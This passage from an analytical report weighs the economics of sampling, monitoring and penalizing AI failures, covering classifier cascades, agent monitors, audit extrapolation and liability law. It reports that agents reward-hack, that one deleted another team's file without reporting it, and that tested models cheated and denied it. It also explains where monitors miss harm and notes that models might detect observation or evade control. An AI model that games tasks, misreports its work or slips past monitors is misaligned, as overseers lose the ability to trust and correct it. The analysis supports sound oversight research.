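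The uncertain update in the earlier example has a 10% chance of failing in 1 of every 1,000 conversations instead of 1 in 100,000, so the firm at first expects about 1,090 failures in the coming month. If the firm finds one failure in the first 1,000 conversations, the chance that the update has the higher failure rate rises from 10% to about 80%, and the expected number of failures in the remaining traffic rises to about 8,100.

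### Faults that every copy shares

Faults shared by every copy of a model are the main reason an AI firm's failure rate can jump. An operator usually runs many copies, all with the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If one employee in a call center of 1,000 misunderstands a policy, about one caller in 1,000 gets a wrong answer. If a model's weights contain the same misunderstanding, every copy can give the wrong answer to anyone who asks about the policy. A shared fault is therefore more harmful, but also easier to find, because a failure in one copy is evidence about all of them.

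If the firm checks a random share s of its traffic and the check is perfect, each failure has a chance s of being found. The chance of missing all of the first m failures is about e^−sm, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/s. At 1% sampling, the firm has a 95% chance of having found at least one failure by the time about 300 have occurred. On average, it finds its first after 1/s failures, or 100. If the check catches only a share d of the failures in the sample, both numbers are divided by d.

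The number of failures before detection does not depend on how often the fault appears, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but also causes failures more slowly. More failures occur after the first detection, while the firm investigates and withdraws the update, and a more frequent fault causes more of them. The table shows both numbers for a 1% sample in the running example.

| Conversations the fault spoils | Time to a 95% chance of detection | Failures by then | Further failures if withdrawal takes a day |
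|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13 minutes | 300 | 33,333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 hours | 300 | 333 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 days | 300 | 3 |

For the most frequent fault, almost all the damage happens after detection, so faster withdrawal would help far more than a larger sample. For the rarest fault, the firm could take a week to respond without much harm, but it would need a larger sample to find it sooner.

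The firm can use these numbers to calculate the best sample size. In the earlier example, a bad update arrives in one month out of 100 and spoils 10,000 conversations, or 1 in 1,000 of that month's conversations. Suppose reviewers read a share s of the replies after they go out, each check costs one cent and always works, the penalty is $1,000 per failure, and the firm withdraws the update at the first failure it finds. The expected monthly cost is then $100,000 × s for checks plus about $10/s for penalties.

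| Share checked | Cost of checks | Expected penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $100 | $10,100 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $10 | $100,010 |

The firm does best by checking 1% of its traffic, and checking all of it is no better than checking none. Taking a day to withdraw a bad update, instead of withdrawing it instantly, adds about $3,300 to the expected monthly cost, whatever the sample size. Cutting that delay to an hour would save more than the whole 1% plan costs.

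The best number of checks grows with the square root of the firm's volume. If a firm with 10 million conversations a month should check 100,000 of them, or 1%, then a firm with a billion that is equally likely to release a bad update should check a million, or 0.1%. The larger firm has 100 times the traffic but needs only ten times as many checks, because it finds the fault after a certain number of failures and those accumulate faster.

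A 1% sample contains about one ordinary failure a month, so a firm that withdrew its model after every failure found in the sample would do so needlessly about once a month. Waiting for three such failures within a few days makes false alarms rare, but it raises the average number of failures before detection from 100 to 300, and the number needed for a 95% chance of detection from 300 to about 630.

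Under a per-incident penalty, the value of a sample depends on how many failures become public. If every failure becomes public, the sample is useless, because the first one triggers the full penalty. If only one in 1,000 does, a bad update that spoils 10,000 conversations is almost certain to cost the firm $10 million. If the firm checks a 1% sample and withdraws the update as soon as it finds a failure, that chance falls to about 9%.

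A common fault may also affect only some users, such as those who write in a less common language. About 300 failures would still occur before a 1% sample is likely to find the fault, all of them affecting that small group. If the group accounts for 1% of traffic, the firm could check a tenth of the group's conversations by adding about 0.1% of total traffic to its sample. It would then have a 95% chance of detecting the fault within roughly 30 failures.

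### Checkers that resemble the model

A sample can reveal a common fault only if the checker recognizes the failures. Many firms use a language model as the checker, and it may have learned the same mistake as the model it checks. In that case a larger sample doesn't help, because the checker passes every reply that contains the mistake.

*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper on liability for professional work done with AI, collects several studies of shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models that erred independently would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

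Goel and colleagues studied language models that grade other models' answers. The nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that more closely resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is a good reason not to rely on a judge's opinion of a similar model, although the correlation does not measure how many failures such a judge misses. Using several judges may not solve the problem. Kuai and colleagues found that, among 18 models from six families, shared training data and similar training methods made the models' errors depend on one another.

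Gorecki and Hardt's results are more reassuring. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but that it was rare for all of them to reject the same person. The extent of the problem probably depends on the task.

Bauer proposes a formula for how much shared errors weaken verification. Let κ be the share of errors that are common to many models, and ξ the extent to which the checker shares them. A check that would otherwise catch a share d of failures catches d × (1 − ξ × κ). If d is 90%, half of all errors are common and ξ is 0.4, the catch rate falls to 72%, and the number of failures before a 1% sample is likely to find a fault rises from about 333 to 417. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects κ to rise as models improve, because training removes each model's individual errors faster than the shared ones. The formula comes from a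 theoretical model, and nobody has measured ξ for a real checker.

An average catch rate can also be misleading for common faults. Suppose a checker recognizes 72% of failures because it always catches some kinds and never catches others. It will find a fault of the first kind quickly, but it will miss one of the second kind however often it occurs. Testing with planted failures won't reveal this unless they include the kinds that the checker misses, and a firm that writes them with the same model will probably leave those out.

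Bauer excludes checks that follow fixed rules, such as compiling a program or reconciling accounts. Looking up a citation in a legal database is one such check, so it would catch an invented case however many models treated it as real. For other failures, people could read a sample of the replies the checker has passed. If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 conversations and the checker never catches it, reading 1,000 passed replies gives a 63% chance of finding it, and reading 3,000 gives 95%.

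### Penalties based on a sample

A regulator can also use a sample to set a per-instance penalty without finding every failure. Suppose an auditor reads 1% of the firm's conversations and charges $1,000 for each failure in that sample. Each failure then costs the firm $10 on average, and at the prevention costs in the running example, the firm would prevent none of its 100 failures. If the auditor instead charges $100,000 for each failure in the sample, the average cost returns to $1,000 and the firm cuts its failures to 50. This is the usual remedy of dividing the penalty by the chance of detection, but here the auditor knows that chance exactly because it chose the sample.

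The United States has spent more than 15 years trying to do this in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide health cover for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, pays each insurer a monthly amount that rises with the number and severity of its members' reported diagnoses. *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (Fiedler, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts the average value of an extra diagnosis of one of the 20 most common conditions at about $3,400 a year. The patient's medical records must support every diagnosis. The government's brief, *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, Raab and Shaw, 2026), says that unsupported diagnoses lead CMS to overpay insurers by more than $10 billion a year, about 7% of what it pays them.

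CMS audits insurers by comparing the diagnoses of a sample of members with their medical records. For years it recovered only the overpayments it found in the sample, which were small. In 2010 it proposed applying the sample's error rate to the insurer's whole contract, and in 2023 it adopted a rule to do so for payments from 2018 onward. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives the example of a $1 billion contract with a 5% error rate in the sample. Under the rule, the insurer would owe $50 million. If CMS recovered only what it found in a sample covering 1% of the payments, the insurer would owe $500,000.

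Extrapolation is practical here because the errors are common. If an auditor checks 200 diagnoses of equal value and finds 10 unsupported, the true error rate is probably between 2.4% and 9%, which puts the overpayment between $24 million and $90 million. The auditor could charge only the lower figure and still recover far more than the errors in the sample. In the running example, by contrast, an auditor who reads 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of finding no failures and charging nothing. If the auditor finds one, the bill is $100,000. Bills calculated this way are correct on average, but a court might hesitate to impose that much on the evidence of one bad reply.

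Extrapolation is also much less useful for a per-incident penalty. One failure in the sample is enough to trigger the penalty, so there is no need to scale the count up to all traffic, and a sample with no failures doesn't show that the rest of the traffic had none.

### The dispute over Medicare audits

Insurers objected that extrapolation would be unfair because CMS used two standards. CMS set the payment for each diagnosis using traditional Medicare claims, most of which it had not checked against medical records, but in an audit it accepted only diagnoses that the records supported.

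Suppose a condition adds $10,000 a year to a patient's costs. In traditional Medicare, 100 patients have the diagnosis on their claims but only 90 have the condition, so the extra cost averages $9,000 per diagnosis. CMS therefore pays private insurers $9,000 for each diagnosis. An insurer with the same error rate gets $900,000 for 100 diagnoses, which covers the extra cost of its 90 patients with the condition. If CMS then takes back $90,000 after an audit for the ten unsupported diagnoses, the insurer has only $810,000 to cover $900,000 in costs.

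In 2012 CMS accepted this argument and promised to estimate the error rate in traditional Medicare and charge insurers only for errors above that rate. If 15 of the insurer's 100 diagnoses were unsupported, it would repay $45,000 for five of them, close to the $50,000 by which CMS had overpaid it. The penalty would grow with each error above the baseline, without the sudden jump that the error-rate bands in food aid create.

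CMS never applied the adjustment in a completed audit, and in 2018 it proposed dropping the adjustment, citing its own study, which had found that errors in traditional Medicare had no systematic effect on payments to insurers. When commenters asked for the study, CMS said it had been misplaced, and then repeated the work. After commenters criticized the new version too, CMS stopped relying on the study and gave legal reasons instead.

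On September 25, 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor struck down the 2023 rule, holding in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2025) that CMS had changed its reasons for dropping the adjustment without giving the public a fair chance to comment. He did not decide whether the adjustment was necessary or whether extrapolation was fair. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) points out that CMS had not yet used extrapolation to set an overpayment in any of these audits.

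The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists briefs up to late May 2026, and the appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet. That court upheld sampling and extrapolation in a traditional Medicare case in 2020, so it is unlikely to object to the method itself.

Shumate and colleagues answer the fairness objection by arguing that an insurer has no right to any payment for a diagnosis that the records don't support, so CMS should recover all of it. If the payment rates are too low, they argue, CMS should correct them, since an adjustment in audits would help only the insurers it audits. They add that Congress requires CMS to reduce insurers' risk scores by at least 5.9% because insurers report diagnoses more intensively than traditional Medicare does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the payments are too low. They also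 cite a 2021 ruling in which another appeals court rejected a similar argument about a different repayment rule and found no evidence that errors in traditional Medicare had distorted the rates.

The insurers' arithmetic is sound if traditional Medicare contains as many unsupported diagnoses as they believe, but neither side has established how many there are. CMS's point about audited and unaudited insurers seems stronger, because rates that are too low would be too low for every insurer. According to Fiedler and colleagues, CMS spent about $150 million on audits for 2011 to 2013, which identified an estimated $683.2 million in overpayments, but by 2023 it had recovered none of the overpayments.

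CMS tried again in November 2026, proposing new changes to the audits that it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion per payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The changes are part of a wider package that would also make it easier to exclude healthcare providers suspected of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

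An AI regulator could create a similar mismatch if it started extrapolating without lowering its penalties. Suppose each failure does $1,000 of harm, and the regulator charges $10,000 because only one failure in ten is normally detected. If it then estimates the total number of failures from a random sample and charges $10,000 for each, a firm with 100 failures would pay about $1 million for $100,000 of harm. The regulator should reduce the penalty to $1,000 when it starts extrapolating, and state this in the proposed rule.

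## What it costs to check everything

A firm can learn from a sample how often its system fails, but to stop individual failures, it has to check every reply before it goes out. For chat, the computing cost of these checks has fallen so far that false alarms now probably cost more. Monitoring an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps, is still expensive.

### Anthropic's two-stage check

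The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These are AI models trained on examples generated from a written set of rules to recognize harmful text, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

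Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a cheaper design, which works as follows:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for harmfulness. It averages the scores of recent tokens, so one odd word does not set it off.
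2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the user's message and the reply to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is too high. This happens to about 0.05% of queries.

The probe escalates about 550 of every 10,000 queries, and the system refuses five. An oversensitive probe is acceptable because a mistaken escalation uses only a little computing time and the user still gets an answer.

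The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations Claude has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

The average cost of a two-stage check is

cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the expensive check.

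Anthropic also tested a version with a small language model in place of the probe. That model cost about a third as much as the main classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 33% + 10%, or 43% of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. The probe is nearly free and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so its total is about 5.5%. This eightfold reduction matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

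*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI agents, uses the same formula. A cheap check settled 74.2% of the agents' steps, and the other 25.8% went to a language model. The share sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the rate of misbehavior rose from 1% to 20%. A firm can therefore estimate this cost from its ordinary traffic, even if it doesn't know its failure rate.

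Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a model as capable as the one being checked could double the cost. They combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash only when the probe was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

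### Comparing the overhead figures

Anthropic gives five different figures for the cost of its new system, because each uses a different baseline.

| Reported cost | Baseline |
|---|---|
| About 1% extra | Running Claude Opus 4 itself |
| 3.5% | The previous generation of classifiers |
| 40 times cheaper | One Haiku-sized classifier that reads every exchange |
| 8 times cheaper | The two-stage version without a probe |
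| 100 times cheaper | The Haiku 4.5 classifier alone, on a test set about weapons |

The top two figures roughly agree. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. But the classifier would cost about the same whichever model it guarded, so it would probably add more than 1% to the cost of running a model cheaper than Opus 4. The two stages also don't account for all of the 40-fold saving, since a newer classifier and more efficient software alone cut the cost to a third.

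The fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a drop of 87%. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the newest system.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The figure covers all flagged queries, including any that were harmful, but those are probably too rare to change it much.

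### What a full check misses

A system that checks all traffic can still miss failures. Testers whom Anthropic paid to defeat the new system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for the previous generation was 0.019. The new system is probably harder to defeat, but the test doesn't prove it, because with only one discovery the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028. The test also doesn't measure how many failures the system catches in ordinary traffic, because most users aren't trying to defeat it.

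A two-stage check also misses every failure that its first stage doesn't escalate. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss on requests to websites. When a small language model called Jev read every request, it flagged 99% of one type of attack. The researchers then tested cheaper first stages that had not seen that type of attack in training and forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev. The share of attacks flagged fell to 79% with one first stage and to 19% with another.

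For short texts, a firm may not need the cheaper stage. At ten million requests a day, *Escalate or Close* puts the cost of checking everything at about $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with Clef, a more expensive model. That is about 0.0025 cents per request for Jev and 0.017 cents for Clef. A chatbot conversation is usually much longer than a web request, but even at 50 times the price, Jev would cost about 0.13 cents per conversation, well below the 0.9 cents that a check is worth in the running example.

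### Why agents cost more to monitor

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the system begins with lightweight classifiers that read activations at every token. They escalate possible problems to a series of more compute-intensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

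The estimate covers training and evaluation, and OpenAI notes that the cost varies widely between workloads. In September the company extended the monitoring to customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as having a "significant compute cost".

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 1% are not directly comparable because Anthropic's classifiers look for one category of harmful content, while OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. But the length of agents' tasks probably explains part of the difference.

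Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one task with a language model:

cost = r × (tokens read) + w × s × (tokens written).

Here r and w are the prices of reading and writing one token, and s is the number of times the monitor repeats each judgment to get an average. Both token counts are totals across all the monitor's checks. If the monitor rereads everything so far at each check, the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of messages. The figures in the table are for 500-token messages, with a check after each one.

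| Messages | Tokens read if it reads each message once | Tokens read if it rereads everything each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a short chat) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 105,000 |
| 72 | 36,000 | 1,314,000 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 10,050,000 |

Rereading the whole conversation after every message, instead of reading it once at the end, makes a short chat 1.5 times as expensive to monitor and a 200-message task about 100 times as expensive. In practice the gap is smaller, because the monitor can reuse stored calculations and can skip checks after messages the agent didn't write. The monitor's own output can also add a lot to the cost. Pramod and colleagues found that asking a monitor to reason step by step made it write 10 to 100 times as much.

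Monitors reread earlier steps because a step that looks harmless alone may be part of a harmful plan. One of Pramod's tests split each harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. A monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, and one given the whole history caught 96%, with both limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless tasks.

A probe can avoid rereading earlier tokens by keeping a summary of fixed size and updating it at each new token. The compute it needs per token then stays the same however long the task gets. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe at the AI developer Reflection AI and described it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a test set of agent tasks.

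Even this probe slowed the system down. When it shared four graphics processors (GPUs) with the model, the model's output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6% but used 25% more hardware, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth. Sharing the GPUs therefore looks cheaper, although it reduces total output more.

Costs on OpenAI's scale can change whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent task costs $5 to run and monitoring adds 20%, or $1. With a catch rate of 90% and a penalty of $1,000 per failure, monitoring breaks even at 1 failure per 900 tasks. A firm whose agents fail less often than that would monitor them only if each missed failure cost it more than $1,000.

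### 5,000 false alarms for 90 failures

If the firm in the running example checks all 10 million monthly conversations and has Anthropic's 0.05% false alarm rate, it gets 5,000 false alarms a month. If it also catches 90 of its 100 failures, 1.8% of its 5,090 alerts are real. Anthropic's classifiers look for a different and probably rarer kind of harm, so the share of their alerts that are real could be even lower.

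If a reviewer who costs $36 an hour spends five minutes on each alert, each review costs $3. The table shows how the firm's costs depend on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Cost of reviewing all alerts | Review cost per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.2% | $114,270 | $1,270 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% | $15,270 | $170 |
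| 0.001% | 100 | 47% | $570 | $6 |

Catching 90 failures saves $90,000 in penalties. At the original 0.38% rate, the reviews alone would cost more than that. At 0.05% they are affordable, but they still cost about fifteen times as much as the computing, which comes to $1,000 a month if a conversation costs one cent to run and checking adds 1% to that.

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten real alerts, so most alerts would still be false. The share of alerts that are real rises much more when failures become common. If a bad update spoils 10,000 conversations, the check catches 9,000 of them, and 64% of alerts are real. The number of alerts also nearly triples, so the firm would probably notice the fault before anyone had read many alerts.

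Long agent tasks give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If each of 200 independent checks had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, 9.5% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. But real errors are not independent, and better monitors do well on long tasks. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. It flagged 5.4% of the harmless tasks in its main test set, which were harder to tell from harmful ones.

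Agent tasks also take longer to review. The median task in that test set had about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words, which would take about an hour to read. At $36 each, 5,090 such reviews would cost $183,000, twice what the firm saves in penalties. A monitor can reduce this cost by marking the suspicious passage. Alfano's team trained their probe on labeled passages instead of whole conversations partly so that it could locate the harm.

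Some alarms concern harm that would never have happened. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the agent sometimes refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. Most of the language models used to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these tasks.

### Blocking a reply or reviewing it later

Blocking every flagged reply automatically would stop the 90 failures and wrongly refuse 5,000 conversations. This saves the firm money if a wrongful refusal costs it less than $18 on average ($90,000 divided by 5,000). The firm pays no reviewers, but it never learns which refusals were mistakes.

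Holding each flagged reply until someone has read it would cost $15,270 and lead to far fewer wrongful refusals. But a chatbot user won't wait hours for an answer, so many of those 5,000 users would leave anyway. Holding works better for an agent whose task already takes hours.

OpenAI sometimes asks the user instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when the monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the system may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. A task that a customer runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Asking users takes few resources, and they often know best what they wanted the agent to do, but it doesn't help when the user is trying to do harm.

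The firm could also send every reply and review the flagged ones later. The reviews would still cost $15,270 but would prevent none of the 90 penalties, because users would already have seen the replies. Later review can only stop the same failure from happening again, so it is worthwhile for faults that repeat, such as a bad update, a false accusation that a chatbot keeps making, or an account that someone keeps misusing. For unrelated failures it saves nothing, and it gives the firm a list of 90 violations that a regulator could demand, which is one reason firms may prefer not to keep records.

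Some checks run while the system is still working. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it, so the user never saw unchecked text. With shared GPUs, this raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

OpenAI's internal monitoring allows much more time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. A pause at that point may be soon enough to stop a long series of failures, but not a single quick one, such as sending stolen data to an outsider. For Astra's customers, OpenAI uses classifiers that stop suspicious activity automatically.

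A monitor can also raise the alarm too early. Pramod and colleagues counted an alert as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. When the harm built up over several requests, monitors that evaluated the agent's actions gave well-timed alerts in only 33% to 50% of harmful tasks, and most of their other alerts came too early. An early alert can still prevent the penalty, but the firm may have to interrupt a task before there is clear evidence that it is harmful.

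### Costs that computing figures leave out

The overall refusal rate is only 0.05%, but the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. If all 5,000 came from the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry and biology, the system would refuse 5% of those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate security work and even some work that appears unrelated to security. A chemist who gets a refusal every few days may cancel a subscription worth far more than $18.

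Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. If people review every alert in the running example, they read 5,000 harmless conversations a month to find 90 failures. Some of those conversations will be about health, money or relationships, and the users may not know that anyone has read them.

Reviewing replies later also requires the firm to store them, and a thief or a careless employee could then expose conversations that no monitor had flagged. Blocking a reply as the model writes it needs much less storage. Anthropic's probe, for example, keeps only one number, a running average, from one token to the next. But if the firm deletes everything else, a wrongly refused user has no record to support a complaint, and the firm cannot find out how many of its 5,000 refusals were mistakes.

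## Whether the reasoning carries over to frontier AI oversight

False citations and missed reminders are cheap failures, and a firm can treat them as a running cost. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fails in small ways too, but one of its failures could also kill many people. Whether the same arithmetic can guide both depends on five premises:

1. Failures recur often enough for the firm to estimate their rate.
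2. Somebody can count them.
3. Their harms add up, so that ten failures do about ten times as much harm as one.
4. The firm survives the failure and can afford to pay for it.
5. Failures do not cluster where nobody checks.

Invented citations meet all five conditions fairly well. Lawyers keep filing them, a judge can count them, each wastes a similar amount of court time, most lawyers can pay a $500 penalty, and opposing counsel reads the whole brief.

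### Low-stakes failures

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behavior over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano wanted to isolate one part of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and was not writing about penalties, but under the same condition a count of failures is a good measure of harm.

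He measures the stakes by ρ × k, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Suppose a conversation in the running example can do at most $1,000 of harm, and the firm needs a day to retrain. Then k is about 333,000, and ρ × k is about $333 million, which is the harm in the worst case, where every conversation fails. A fault that causes 1 in 1,000 conversations to fail would do about $333,000 of harm. But if a single decision could do $100 billion of harm, the stakes would be at least $100 billion however quickly the firm retrained.

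Christiano wants the system's total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T, where T is the number of decisions. Quadrupling the number of decisions would then double the limit on the total shortfall and halve the limit on the average shortfall per decision. He can prove this only for a mathematically simple class of training problems, but based on experiments so far, he expects something similar for neural networks.

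The definition also rules out any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control. Even then, Christiano does not think low stakes guarantee safety. Conditions could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand", and nobody could count the harms as they added up.

### Cheating rates at volume

Some failures of frontier models are common enough to count. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the way its work is scored instead of doing the job. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up space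 in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The next table uses rates from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column assumes that monitoring a task costs $1 and catches 90% of cheating, as in the earlier agent example.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Cheating runs per million tasks | Monitoring pays if one costs more than |
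|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | $139 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | $27 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | $14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | $1.77 |

At these rates a firm can easily estimate how often its agents fail, because it would find 100 cases of cheating in about 12,500 of Astra's tasks, or in about 160 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. With a penalty of $1,000 per case, it should monitor every task whichever model it uses. With that monitoring, the expected penalty would still be $0.80 per task for Astra and $62.80 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a task costs $5 to run, a firm using Gemini 3.8 Flash would do better to change models than to improve its monitoring.

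Real rates could be much lower, since most ordinary work probably offers fewer chances to cheat than a test for cheating. The average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A firm whose work resembled that one scenario would face a rate 25 times the published one. The published rate also gives each cheating run the same weight, though an agent that inflates its own score may do no damage outside the test, while one that deletes a colleague's file may destroy days of work.

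Counting failures also requires independent evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A firm therefore can't count this kind of failure by asking its agents how the work went.

Small failures may also be evidence about large ones. Cawley (2026) quotes a warning to that effect in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions research, published by Anthropic in August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If small failures do point to larger ones, penalizing each small failure would also help prevent a catastrophe, though nobody knows how much.

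### When one failure is enough

A firm cannot estimate the rate of catastrophes from experience. By the rule of three, it would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% a year. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but Gray Swan's record includes reports on five new models from two developers dated between November 10 and November 18, 2026.

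Whether the harms add up depends on how often a failure escalates. If every failure caused an irreversible loss, the chance of that loss with x expected failures would be 1 − e^−x, the formula for a per-incident penalty. Reducing expected failures from 100 to ten would barely lower that chance. If only one failure in a million escalates, 100 failures a month create a monthly risk of 1 in 10,000, and halving the failures halves the risk. As long as a catastrophe is unlikely, each failure adds about the same expected harm, so a per-instance charge still makes sense in principle.

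Under a per-instance penalty, a firm pays for one failure, learns what it cost and becomes more careful before the next. This may not work after an irreversible loss, because there may be no next failure to penalize, and possibly no firm left to pay or court left to enforce payment. The threat of a penalty could still deter the firm in advance, but only up to the amount it can pay.

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause takes too little care, because it ignores the part it would never pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, so the spending would benefit society. But it would reduce the developer's own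 expected loss by only $50 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the money. Raising the penalty to $1 trillion would not change this, because the developer still has only $10 billion to lose.

The earlier formula implies that a firm that could pay for only a tenth of the harm would tolerate a failure rate ten times as high as a firm that could pay for all of it.

Checks are also less reliable in frontier AI oversight. If a system could tell when it was being observed, its behavior in a random sample would no longer represent its behavior elsewhere. And some of the most dangerous work takes place inside the developer, before a model has any customer traffic for an auditor to sample.

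### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act count

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophe by its size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of three things:

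- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking its own published safety framework. The fine can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer that met these requirements would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model killed 1,000 people. The victims could still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

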